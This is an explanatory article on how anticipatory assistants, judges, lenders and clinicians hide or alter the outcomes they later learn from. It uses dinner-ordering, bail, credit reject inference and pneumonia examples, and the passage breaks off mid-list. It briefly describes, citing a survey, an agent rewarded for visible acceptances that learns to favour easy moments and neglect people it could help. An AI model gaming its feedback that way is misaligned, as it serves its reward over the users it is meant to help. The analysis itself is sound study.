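# Anticipatory Action and Missing Feedback in Preference Learning

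## What an assistant stops seeing when it acts first

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they say and do. Much of its evidence comes from ordinary use, such as when someone asks for a thing, accepts a suggestion, cancels an order or complains. Digital assistants increasingly act before anyone asks. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants on phones, watches, speakers and in cars that issue reminders, suggest actions and start conversations on their own. An *anticipatory action* is one an agent takes because it predicts that a person wants something, before the person has asked for it. The alternative is *waiting*, in which the agent does nothing and leaves the person free to ask. Each choice produces some evidence about the person and rules out the evidence the other would have produced.

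Suppose an assistant is allowed to order dinner before its user asks. Over 1,000 evenings, the user wants dinner ordered on 480 of 600 weekdays (80%) and 120 of 400 weekend days (30%), or 60% of all evenings. The user is also unusually reliable about asking. If the assistant waits, they always ask on the evenings they want dinner ordered, and never on the others. The assistant does not know these figures and observes only what happens after each of its own decisions.

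Real products are close to acting first. *Gopuff Adds AI Shopping Assistant That Predicts Next Grocery Order* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the delivery company Gopuff has added an assistant called Go, a project with xAI, to its shopping app. The assistant predicts a customer's next order, and the only further step would be to place it.

### Two signals, never both

Suppose the assistant orders a curry at six on Tuesday, and the user eats it. The user would have asked for dinner at seven on 480 of 600 weekdays, but Tuesday's record doesn't show whether Tuesday was one of them. On Wednesday the assistant waits, and the user asks. This shows that they wanted dinner ordered, but not how they would have reacted to an unrequested curry at six. They might have been delighted, or they might have had a restaurant in mind and cancelled the order.

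Statisticians use the term *potential outcomes* for these, meaning what would happen under a given decision, whether or not anyone took it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives every unit of study two potential responses, one under a treatment and one under a control. He calls the impossibility of observing both on the same unit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his plainest example, a schoolchild spends a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one, so nobody can see that child's test score after both. Holland points out that flicking a light switch shows what the room is like either way only if we assume the light would otherwise have stayed as it was, which we couldn't assume if the bulb had been flickering for no reason. The dinner case is closer to the schoolchild's, because the assistant cannot repeat Tuesday to see the result of a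 different decision.

For an assistant, the two potential outcomes are different kinds of signal. A *request* signals that the person wants something and can appear only if the assistant waits. An *objection* is a cancellation, correction, undo or complaint, and can appear only after the assistant has acted.

| | Would the user have asked? | Would the user have objected? |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant waits** | Visible, as a request or its absence | Invisible: there is nothing to object to |
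| **Assistant orders first** | Invisible: dinner is already on its way | Visible, as an objection or its absence |

Every evening falls in one row, so no evening fills both columns. In symbols, let $R_i = 1$ if the user would ask on evening $i$ were the assistant to wait, and $O_i = 1$ if the user would object were it to order. Let $D_i = 1$ when the assistant orders and $0$ when it waits. The signal that reaches the record is

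$$S_i = (1 - D_i)\,R_i + D_i\,O_i .$$

One of the two terms is always multiplied by zero. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, write the standard causal problem in nearly this form and treat it as a missing-data problem in which the decision determines which value goes missing. Following a textbook by Gelman and colleagues, they distinguish *intentional* missing data, which a study's design makes unavoidable, from *unintentional* missing data, such as an unreturned survey form. The dinner gap is intentional in this sense, so even a perfectly reliable logging system would have it.

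Ding and Li add that the data contain no information about how the two potential outcomes are related. Suppose we knew that this user would ask for dinner on 60% of evenings and would object to an unasked order on 30%. The user might object only to dinners they did not want. Or they might like to choose, and so object to half the dinners they would have asked for an hour later. These two kinds of user need quite different assistants, but we can't distinguish them from the two percentages alone.

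The notation also relies on an unstated assumption that Tuesday's decision doesn't affect Wednesday's potential outcomes. Ding and Li state this condition of the framework as no interference between units. It fails if, for example, curry left over from Tuesday changes Wednesday's potential outcomes.

### The log and the rule behind it

The assistant's *log* records the situation, the decision and any signal that followed on each occasion. In the dinner example, the recorded situation is just the kind of day. A *decision rule* takes the recorded situation and returns a decision. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which discusses courts, hospitals and welfare offices, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe the most common kind, which predicts a quantity and acts whenever the prediction passes a threshold. With a threshold of one half, an assistant that somehow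 had the right percentages would order on every weekday, since 80% is above the threshold, and wait on every weekend day, since 30% is below it.

That rule seems sensible, though it buys an unwanted dinner on 120 weekdays and leaves the user to ask for dinner on 120 weekend days. It also puts all 600 weekdays in the bottom row of the table and all 400 weekend days in the top row, so after 1,000 evenings the log contains no weekday requests and no objections to weekend orders.

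The *propensity* is the probability that the agent takes a given action in a given recorded situation. The term comes from medical and social statistics, where *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) defined the propensity score as the probability of receiving a particular treatment given the recorded characteristics of the case. Under the threshold rule, the propensity to order is 1 on weekdays and 0 on weekend days. Under a rule that orders on nine weekdays in ten and one weekend day in ten, with the exceptions chosen at random, the propensities are 0.9 and 0.1. The two rules behave alike on most evenings, but under the second the log also contains some weekday requests and some reactions to weekend orders.

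Researchers studying patients usually have to estimate propensities because doctors don't record how likely they were to prescribe something else, but software can record this probability. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that take the initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) include it in the minimum record they want for each decision, along with what the agent could observe, which actions were open to it, which one it chose, and whether the user saw, accepted, rejected or undid the result.

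### Why a request goes missing

Two logs with the same number of missing requests can differ greatly in usefulness, depending on why the requests are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that produced the gaps. His answer depended on a condition he named *missing at random*. Later statisticians built a classification of three kinds of missing data around this condition, and the dinner assistant can produce all three.

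Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin every evening and orders if it lands heads. Whether a request is missing then depends only on the coin, not on the kind of day or the user's appetite, so the data are *missing completely at random*. In Ding and Li's comparison, this corresponds to the simplest randomized experiment.

Now let it order on nine weekdays in ten and one weekend day in ten, again by lot. Requests go missing far more often on weekdays, which are also the evenings when the user most often wants dinner. Among weekdays, though, the lot takes no notice of what the user wants. Of the weekdays on which the assistant waits, about 80% bring a request, and about 80% of the weekdays on which it ordered would have brought one too. This is missing at random: whether a value is missing depends only on recorded information, and not on the missing value itself. Formally,

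$$P(D_i = 1 \mid R_i, O_i, X_i) = P(D_i = 1 \mid X_i),$$

where $X_i$ is the recorded situation, here the kind of day.

Finally, suppose the assistant has a microphone. It hears the user sigh about the state of the fridge and places an order, but nobody stores the audio, so the log still shows only "weekday, ordered". The assistant now orders mostly on weekdays when the user was about to ask, and waits on weekdays when the fridge is full. The data are *missing not at random* because, even among weekdays, a request is more likely to be missing when the user would have made it. Ding and Li match this to an observational study with unmeasured confounding, where something outside the data influenced both the treatment and the result. They warn that the data cannot directly confirm that such an influence is absent.

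The phrase "missing at random" misleads in two ways. The condition doesn't require randomness, and it doesn't guarantee that the log contains the data needed to fill the gaps. The threshold rule that orders on every weekday satisfies the equation above because the log records the kind of day, which fully determines the decision. Nothing outside the log drove the gaps, but the log still contains no weekday requests. A separate requirement, *overlap*, is that every action under study must have had some chance of being taken in every relevant situation.

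*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) shows that statisticians have used the phrase for two different conditions. Rubin's original 1976 definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors mean every pattern that could have occurred. If the assistant with the microphone hears no sighs for a fortnight, it never orders, and no request is missing. The fortnight's data therefore automatically meet Rubin's definition. They fail the wider one, because the assistant's rule would have hidden requests selectively if the user had sighed. The wider definition is the useful one for judging an assistant, because the assistant will still be following the same rule after the fortnight ends.

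An assistant that predicts well will act mostly on evenings when the user would have asked, but this need not ruin its data. If the log keeps everything the prediction used, two evenings that look identical in the log had the same chance of an order, so missingness does not depend on the missing value once the log is taken into account. The damage comes from inputs that affect the decision but are not kept in the log. The condition still holds when the assistant learns from logged results. Ding and Li accept a design in which each assignment depends on the recorded results of earlier ones, as happens when an assistant revises its rule after a week of cancellations.

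### Timers, instructions and anticipation

An unprompted dinner is not always an anticipatory action. Tang and colleagues define a proactive intervention relative to the instructions the system already has. The agent must introduce something those instructions did not settle, such as the occasion or the goal, and it must have been able to stay silent or do something else. It must choose based on its beliefs about the user and the likely consequences, and it must aim at least partly to benefit a shared task or to provide a benefit the user would endorse.

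A timer fails this definition. If the user has set the app to order pad thai every Thursday at seven, the app moves first on Thursday, but the user made the decision when they set it. The same goes for carrying out an explicit request: when the user says "get me a pizza" and the assistant picks the pizzeria, Tang and colleagues count the choice as a detail of something already asked for. In both cases the user's want entered the record before the system acted, so the system staked nothing on a guess about whether they wanted dinner. (The Thursday timer does hide whether the user would have asked on that particular Thursday. But it hides it on a schedule the user chose, whatever the assistant predicts.)

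The survey's category is somewhat wider than anticipatory action. It sorts an agent's options into staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, and an unprompted "Shall I order dinner?" can count as an intervention. That question interrupts the user, but the assistant has not yet acted on the predicted want. Prediction alone isn't anticipatory action either. Tang and colleagues cite work on human–robot interaction that separates anticipating a person's next step from taking the initiative on that prediction. An assistant can predict every evening that the user will want dinner without losing any requests, as long as it stays silent.

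### Selective feedback

The survey calls the resulting problem *selective feedback*. A system gets feedback when a user rejects a poor suggestion, but if it stays silent, it gets no information about whether help was needed. Tang and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for visible acceptances will come to favor moments when acceptance is easy, and may pass over people it could have helped.

In their account, the blind spot comes from waiting, whereas in the dinner example both waiting and acting first create one. The difference arises because the dinner user always asks, so waiting fully reveals what they want. Real users forget to ask, do not know the assistant could help, or give up and cook, and the waiting assistant then records only *silence*, the absence of any signal, whatever the cause. The dinner user is therefore a favorable case, and the gaps that remain even with this user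 come from acting first.

Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Deep Personalization* with Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. When Coco steps in, the system records whether the user engages or rejects the help. The team saw that learning from those reactions alone could teach Coco to step in less and less, leaving it with fewer reactions to learn from. So a model also reviews the moments when Coco held off, looking for signs that the user later needed help, which are repeating the same operation, getting stuck, or explicitly calling on an AI. If it finds any, it marks the earlier silence as a mistake. Shao and colleagues concede that these marks indicate possible openings for help rather than confirmed preferences. The marks also correct only one row of the table, because the scan can find a request that followed waiting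 but not one that the user would have made if Coco hadn't stepped in.

The same gap appears when the action is a piece of text. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), a language model drafts a response, predicts how the user will reply, and may revise the draft before showing anything. The user replies only to the draft they are shown. To train the predictions for discarded drafts, the researchers ask a simulated user after the exchange how it would have replied to each one. This supplies all the missing replies because a simulated user can respond to drafts it wasn't shown during the exchange. A person who has just eaten the curry can also be asked whether they would have ordered one, but their answer may differ from the one they would have given while hungry.

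An assistant that acts first can lose feedback in two ways. In some settings, the outcome exists only for cases that went one way, as is often true of lending and bail decisions, a pattern known as selective labels. In others, the outcome is recorded, but the action has already altered it. The log may not reveal the loss. If the dinner user eats whatever arrives without comment, the threshold rule leaves the same weekday log whether they would have asked on 480 weekdays or on 100. Holland saw two general ways around the fundamental problem of causal inference, though he noted that both rest on assumptions that are usually untestable. One can assume that this Tuesday is like an earlier Tuesday on which the assistant waited, or estimate an average over many evenings instead of the effect on a single one, using the evenings that went one way to stand in for those that went the other.

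## Labels that exist only after one decision

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that defendant would have come back for the court date. Liu and colleagues report that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools, which judges consult when choosing among release, release with conditions, money bail and detention. The tools predict whether a defendant will miss the court date or commit a new crime. Developers build them from data on past defendants, but that data can't show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

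Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use bail to illustrate a wider pattern. A *label* is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. For defendant $i$, let $X_i$ be the recorded features, such as age and past arrests. Let $D_i = 1$ if the judge releases the defendant and $0$ otherwise, and let $Y_i^* = 1$ if the defendant would fail to appear when released. Data have *selective labels* when $Y_i^*$ enters the record only if $D_i = 1$. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) expresses the recorded outcome as a product:

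$$Y_i = D_i \, Y_i^* .$$

A zero here can mean either that the defendant was released and appeared in court or that the judge never released the defendant. The $D_i$ column distinguishes the two cases, so the notation is harmless as long as the analyst keeps that column.

A model trained on the released defendants estimates $P(Y^* = 1 \mid X, D = 1)$, but the judge needs $P(Y^* = 1 \mid X)$, which covers all defendants. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, judges release 700 of them, and 70 of those (10%) miss their court date. The same rate would hold for the other 300 if the judges had chosen whom to release at random. But if they detained the defendants who seemed evasive in the courtroom, the rate among the 300 is probably higher, and the released defendants' records don't show how much higher. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) points out that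 economists have long studied this problem as endogenous sample selection.

The missing labels affect testing as well as training. Anyone trying to show that a risk score would outperform judges has to test it on defendants the judges chose to release. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the core difficulty is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system the new tool is supposed to improve.

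### What lenders infer about people they refused

A lender can't observe whether an applicant it refuses would have repaid the loan. Outcomes are also missing for applicants who turn down the terms they are offered, probably for private reasons that the lender hasn't recorded. Lenders still have to score everyone who applies, so the industry has developed a family of methods called *reject inference*, which try to compensate for the missing outcomes of refused applicants.

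These methods are hard to test because the data needed to check them are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested them using an unusual sample from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Among 39,579 applicants accepted in the usual way, 39% defaulted, meaning they fell behind for at least three consecutive months, compared with 66% of those approved at random. Collecting the random sample therefore meant making about 1,300 bad loans.

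These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many of the applicants Monedo refused would have defaulted. Kozodoi and colleagues put its past acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. The data set doesn't reflect that rate because it holds more accepted than refused applications. If both groups of borrowers came from the same pool of applicants, between 73% and 84% of refused applicants would have defaulted, and the other 16% to 27% would have repaid.

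Kozodoi and colleagues trained a scoring model with each of several reject-inference methods, then tested all the models on the randomly approved loans. The last column below shows the default rate among the applicants each model would have accepted, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| What the lender does about refused applicants | What this assumes | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | Patterns among accepted borrowers carry over to everyone | 23.9% |
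| Labels them all as defaulters | None of them would have repaid | 31.4% |
| Labels them by a credit bureau's score | The bureau's score separates good from bad among them | 25.1% |
| Labels them with a model trained on accepted loans, using a fixed cutoff | That model's predictions hold for people unlike its training data | 24.6% |
| Groups them by score and assigns each group a default rate ("parceling") | The analyst knows how much riskier they are than accepted borrowers with the same score | 24.0% |
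| Gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them | Among people with the same features, default does not depend on acceptance | 23.5% |
| Models acceptance and default jointly (Heckman's method) | Unrecorded factors link the two in a specified statistical form | 23.8% |
| Labels only a selected few of them ("bias-aware self-learning") | Confident predictions are mostly right for refused applicants not too unlike accepted ones | 22.1% |

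Most of these barely improve on ignoring refused applicants, and several do worse. Labeling all refused applicants as defaulters performs worst, which makes sense if at least a sixth of them would have repaid. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that reweighting assumes default is independent of acceptance. Given the recorded features, this can hold when a formula makes every decision from stored data. It fails when a loan officer overrides the formula because of something the data set leaves out, such as a court judgment. Heckman's method allows for such overrides, but in a simulation it beat self-learning only once people overrode more than a fifth of the formula's decisions. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so they involved no such overrides.

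Kozodoi and colleagues' own method performs best. It first sets aside the refused applicants who least resemble accepted ones, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who most resemble them, because they add little. A simple model then labels the remaining cases it is most confident about, marking more of them bad than good. A stronger model trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats until the stronger model's estimated performance stops improving. The method deliberately leaves much of the bias in place. When the researchers labeled more of the refused applicants, errors in the assigned labels reduced accuracy more than the decrease in bias improved it.

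Better evaluation of the model turned out to matter more than better training. In a simulated lending market, a lender that tested its model on accepted loans expected a default rate of about 1.4%, but the true rate among new applicants it would accept was about 21%. The proposed remedy keeps the real outcomes of accepted loans and draws random outcomes for refused applicants, using default probabilities from an existing score. It measures the model's performance on the combined set and averages the results over many draws. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in estimating one standard accuracy measure from 0.123 to 0.011. Kozodoi and colleagues calculate that better evaluation would add about $29 of profit on an average loan of $375, compared with about $3 from better training, assuming the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes.

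### Patients nobody tested

The same problem arises in medicine when researchers measure how accurate a diagnostic test is. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Only a biopsy can establish whether a man has cancer, and doctors recommend one only when his PSA is above some threshold, so researchers know the true diagnosis mainly for men with high results. *Verification bias* is the distortion that results when the test under study affects who gets the definitive check.

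Suppose 1,000 men take the blood test, with these invented results:

| PSA result | Men | Men who had a biopsy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Low | 800 | 40 | 2 |

Of the 82 men with a confirmed cancer, 80 had a high PSA, so the test appears to catch 98% of cancers. But doctors took biopsies from most of the men with high results and very few of the others. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a correction, published by Begg and Greenes in 1983, that applies the proportions found among biopsied patients to the rest. Half of the biopsied men with high results had cancer, which suggests 100 cancers among all 200 men with high results. One in twenty of the biopsied men with low results had it, which suggests 40 among all 800. By these estimates, the test catches 100 of 140 cancers, or 71%, and its *specificity*, the share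 of healthy men with a low result, rises from 32% to 88%.

The correction assumes that, among men with the same PSA result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than those who did not. This is the missing-at-random assumption again, with the test result as the recorded information. The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few cases. It would be 83% if the 40 biopsies had found one cancer, and 63% if they had found three. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* is a simulation study, and the conclusion in its title is about exactly this situation, in which few patients with the disease have a negative test. If doctors had taken no biopsies from men with low results, there would be no proportion to apply.

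Researchers often missed the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognized verification bias. It also cites a later review of 112 studies in major journals, which found the bias in 54%.

A worse mistake is to record untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) found in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that this is common in machine learning for hospitals. For example, many models that predict sepsis take their labels from definitions based on laboratory tests, so an untested patient counts as negative. Researchers do this because a model trained only on tested patients may apply to only a small fraction of the hospital's patients. In the notation above, they keep the product $Y_i = D_i Y_i^*$, where $D_i$ now means "tested", and treat every zero as a healthy patient.

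The damage depends on who gets tested. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 who are ill, and doctors test 80% of the first group and 40% of the second without regard to illness. The record shows 160 ill patients in the first group and 80 in the second. A model given the group, or features that stand in for it, will learn that patients in the second group are half as likely to be ill. Chang and colleagues call unequal testing rates *disparate censorship*, and use the term *undertesting* when the rates differ between patients at equal risk.

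Unequal testing doesn't always make a model less accurate for one group than for another. Chang and colleagues show that if two groups have the same mix of features, and the features predict disease equally well in both, the model ranks patients equally well in each, because the features don't distinguish the groups. Its risk estimates would still be too low, but equally so for both. They consider such perfect similarity unlikely in practice.

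Chang and Wiens (2024) propose a correction in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. One model learns to predict disease from tested patients, and another learns to predict who gets tested. Each untested patient then receives the first model's estimate, say 0.3, as a provisional label in place of the recorded zero. The disease model trains again on the real and provisional labels together, and the two steps alternate until the estimates settle. Training also includes a penalty when the predicted chance of disease multiplied by the predicted chance of being tested differs from the recorded label. Because the recorded label for an untested patient is zero, the penalty lowers the disease estimate, most of all where testing was likely. This offsets the higher recorded disease rate that a group gets from being tested more. Where the chance of testing is zero, the penalty has no effect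 and the method learns nothing about the patient.

The results are good, but a much simpler fix sometimes does better. In one simulated setting, doctors tested a quarter of all patients, and the group with half as much disease was twice as likely to be tested. Chang and Wiens scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. The median score was 0.657 when untested patients were counted as healthy, 0.787 with the new method, and 0.815 when untested patients were simply dropped. But the new method was more consistent across different relationships between disease and the features, with a worst score of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for dropping untested patients.

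Chang and Wiens also used records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had been tested for sepsis, and hid some of the results to imitate biased testing. In the setting they highlight, their method scored 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the results. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller accuracy gap between Black and white patients, but one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

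### Similar problems with different remedies

A lender that opens in a new city will also meet applicants unlike those in its records. Statisticians call this *covariate shift* if only the mix of features has changed and people with the same features still default at the same rate. The lender can collect the new city's outcomes by doing business there, since no decision has hidden them. With selective labels, accepted and refused applicants come from a single population, and the lender's own choices created the differences between the two groups. The same reweighting can serve for both problems if those choices used only recorded features. Otherwise, accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded features may default at different rates, which reweighting does not fix.

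A borrower who took a two-year loan in January and is still paying in June has no final outcome yet. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, calls this *censoring*. The lender knows that the borrower has kept paying for five months, and it can learn the final outcome by waiting. A refused applicant never starts the loan, so waiting will not show whether they would have repaid it.

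*Bandit feedback*, named after slot machines, is harder to distinguish from labels that exist only after one decision. A website that shows a visitor one of ten headlines records whether the visitor clicks on it, but gets no information about the other nine. Every headline produces some result when shown, whereas Kozodoi and colleagues point out that refusing a loan produces none. A lender that cares only about profit could record each refusal as earning zero and treat lending as a bandit problem. But the lender needs to know whether a refusal was a mistake to evaluate its scoring model, and the zero doesn't show that. Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt a standard method for bandit data to use it on Monedo's loans, and its estimates of the default rate were less accurate than estimates that ignored refused applicants.

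### When the experts all agree

Suppose a court records everything that influences its judges' release decisions. The standard correction weights each released defendant by $1/P(D = 1 \mid X)$, so if judges release one in fifty defendants of some kind, each released defendant stands in for fifty. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this correction often fails even with such complete records, because no judge releases certain defendants. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for bail. Weighting cannot produce an estimate for a group with no released defendants. The data are missing at random, but overlap fails, as it does for the dinner assistant that orders on every weekday.

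De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is typical of selective labels because the decision that hides the outcome is a prediction of that outcome. A doctor who can confidently rule out a disease never orders the test, so the cases people find easiest never get a label. A model trained on the remaining cases has to extrapolate to the easy ones and may get them badly wrong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also relies on both conditions, missing at random and overlap, to get a single answer instead of a range.

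Their solution is to treat the agreement as evidence. Every case has a decision even when it has no outcome, so a model of the experts' decisions has no missing labels. Where that model puts the chance of an outcome-revealing decision below 5%, De-Arteaga and colleagues fill in the outcome the experts evidently expected. They then apply the usual weights to the rest. (Lakkaraju and colleagues do the reverse and use differences among decision-makers to evaluate models.)

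They tried this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, and the data include it only for investigated reports. Filling in the missing labels did not change overall accuracy, probably because the model could confidently predict only a few of the decisions not to investigate. In a version with partly artificial data, where workers confidently and correctly dismissed many calls, a model trained only on observed outcomes did much worse. The importance of the missing group therefore depends on how often the experts really do all agree.

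The reason decision-makers agree also matters. New Hampshire's judges may all detain a murder defendant because the law requires it, so their agreement is not evidence that the defendant would skip court. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, accept that the model would learn exclusionary policies and shared prejudices, and that one cannot distinguish these from expertise using records of decisions alone.

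The 2021 paper addresses one kind of false agreement. Usually only one expert sees each case, so apparent consensus may come from a single night-shift worker who handles all the calls of some type. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate how much a predicted decision would change if each expert's past decisions counted slightly more, and they accept a consensus only when it doesn't depend on one or a few people. They tested the method on simulated emergency-room triage. This time outcomes were visible for every patient but captured only part of what made a patient urgent. Adding the experts' agreed decisions raised the ranking score from 0.796 to about 0.86, even when the experts made many mistakes on other patients. When every simulated expert turned away every woman, adding the agreed decisions lowered the score from 0.795 to 0.602.

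### One hidden outcome or two

A lender could in principle close its gap by accepting every applicant for a month. This would be expensive, but everyone who took the loan would repay or default, and lending would hide nothing the lender wanted to know about default. The dinner assistant has no such option, since waiting hides objections and ordering hides requests. In effect it has two selective-label problems tied to one decision, and whatever fills one gap opens the other. The overlap it needs is stricter as a result. The lender needs $P(D = 1 \mid X) > 0$ for every kind of applicant. An assistant that wants to learn about both requests and objections needs

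$$0 < P(D = 1 \mid X) < 1$$

for every kind of evening, where $D = 1$ now means that it orders.

The mistake in the hospital example can also be made here. The assistant that orders on nine weekdays in ten and one weekend day in ten, chosen at random, waits on 60 of the 600 weekdays and gets 48 requests. It waits on 360 of the 400 weekend days and gets 108. Someone who counts every evening without a request as an evening when the user didn't want dinner will find a rate of 8% on weekdays and 27% at weekends, which makes it look as if the user wants dinner ordered more often at weekends. Among the evenings when the assistant waited, the rates are 80% on weekdays and 30% at weekends.

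Expert agreement is less useful for filling in missing labels here than in a courtroom or a clinic. When a doctor never orders a test for certain patients, that decision adds information because it draws on training and experience the model lacks. An assistant that orders dinner every weekday is just as consistent, but its decisions are based only on its own predictions. Copying those decisions into the missing labels would record that the user wanted dinner ordered on all 600 weekdays, when the true number is 480.

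## Outcomes changed by acting early

An *altered outcome* is one that a decision changed before it was recorded, so the record doesn't show what would have happened without that decision. For example, when a hospital treats a patient early, the outcome in the patient's file is partly a result of the treatment. An altered outcome is harder to notice than a missing one, such as the repayment history absent from a lender's file on a refused applicant.

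### Why asthma appeared to protect people

Pneumonia caught outside hospital affects more than three million people a year in the United States and leads to over a million hospital admissions, according to slides from Brunel University (2018). In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared the methods in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997).

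One method produced rules that people could read, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than for pneumonia patients in general. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well enough to bring their death rate below average. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. More data would not have removed the pattern, because it was not a sampling error.

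The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one data set, a network scored 0.86 at ranking patients by risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. Both models had learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the weight that logistic regression gave to asthma and change it by hand. They could have repaired the network too, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to find out what similar patterns it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, which could lead a network to rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home.

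Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project, 1,542 of whom had died. It too linked asthma to lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. The 46 features cover medical history, examination findings, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not whether the patient went to intensive care.

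### Two risks for the same patient

Let $D_i = 1$ if patient $i$ receives intensive care and $0$ otherwise. Let $Y_i^1 = 1$ if the patient would die with intensive care, and $Y_i^0 = 1$ if they would die without it. The hospital records

$$Y_i = (1 - D_i)\,Y_i^0 + D_i\,Y_i^1 .$$

With selective labels, only one of the two decisions produces an outcome. Here both do, and both outcomes go into the same column. A model trained on that column estimates $P(Y = 1 \mid X)$, the risk under current care. A doctor deciding who needs intensive care also has to know $P(Y^0 = 1 \mid X)$, the risk without it. These invented figures show how far apart the two can be:

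| Patients | Number | Would die without intensive care | Receive intensive care | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | All | 50 (5%) |
| Without asthma | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | None | 900 (10%) |

Asthma doubles the risk of death without intensive care, but asthmatic patients die half as often as the others because the hospital sends all of them to intensive care. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatic patients and 10% for the others is accurate as long as the hospital keeps doing this. If the hospital used those predictions to choose whom to send home, it would start with the asthmatic patients, and 200 out of every 1,000 of them would die instead of 50.

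*From algorithms to action* describes this assumption as part of the question that ordinary outcome models answer, which is how a patient will fare if doctors keep making the same decisions. In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) call the other target, the risk if nobody intervenes, the *treatment-naive* risk. They warn that a model that ignores it will class high-risk patients as low-risk, because past treatment lowered the risk of similar patients. Ideally, researchers would develop the model on untreated patients. But as *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* points out, doctors usually decide on treatment partly by the risk they perceive, so untreated patients are likely to differ from the rest.

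In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) reject as overstated the claim that prediction models without a causal basis may be futile or actively harmful. They argue that a prediction model is meant to estimate someone's chance of an outcome from known characteristics, whether or not those characteristics cause it. This is a good defense of a forecast that doesn't change treatment, such as one for planning how many beds a hospital will need, but a weaker defense of one used to decide who gets a bed.

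If the record shows who received intensive care, an analyst can turn an altered outcome into a missing one by deleting the outcomes of treated patients. The methods for selective labels then apply, under the same conditions as before. In the table, this would delete the outcomes of every asthmatic patient, so overlap fails and no data remain for estimating their untreated risk. But the deleted outcomes contain some information. If intensive care never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, the 50 asthmatic patients who died despite it would also have died without it. The untreated risk for asthmatic patients is therefore at least 5%, whereas a lender has no such minimum for the default risk of applicants it refused.

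### Retraining a score that worked

Sperrin and colleagues were replying to Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), who had warned that prognostic models would become "victims of their own success". Lenert and colleagues argued that a useful model leads doctors to treat the patients it flags. Fewer of those patients then come to harm, so the features that used to signal danger no longer do, and the model's measured accuracy falls. They wanted models to include the treatments as well as the outcome. Sperrin and colleagues agree about the problem but think including treatments isn't enough. In their view, a model should estimate the outcome separately under each possible decision, which requires explicit causal methods.

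The usual response to falling accuracy is to retrain on recent data. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, work out what happens next:

1. In the first round, nobody has a score. Analysts collect patients' features $X$ and later outcomes $Y$, and fit a score $\rho_0$ that estimates $E[Y \mid X]$.
2. In the second round, doctors see $\rho_0$ before the outcome occurs, and they do more for patients with high scores.
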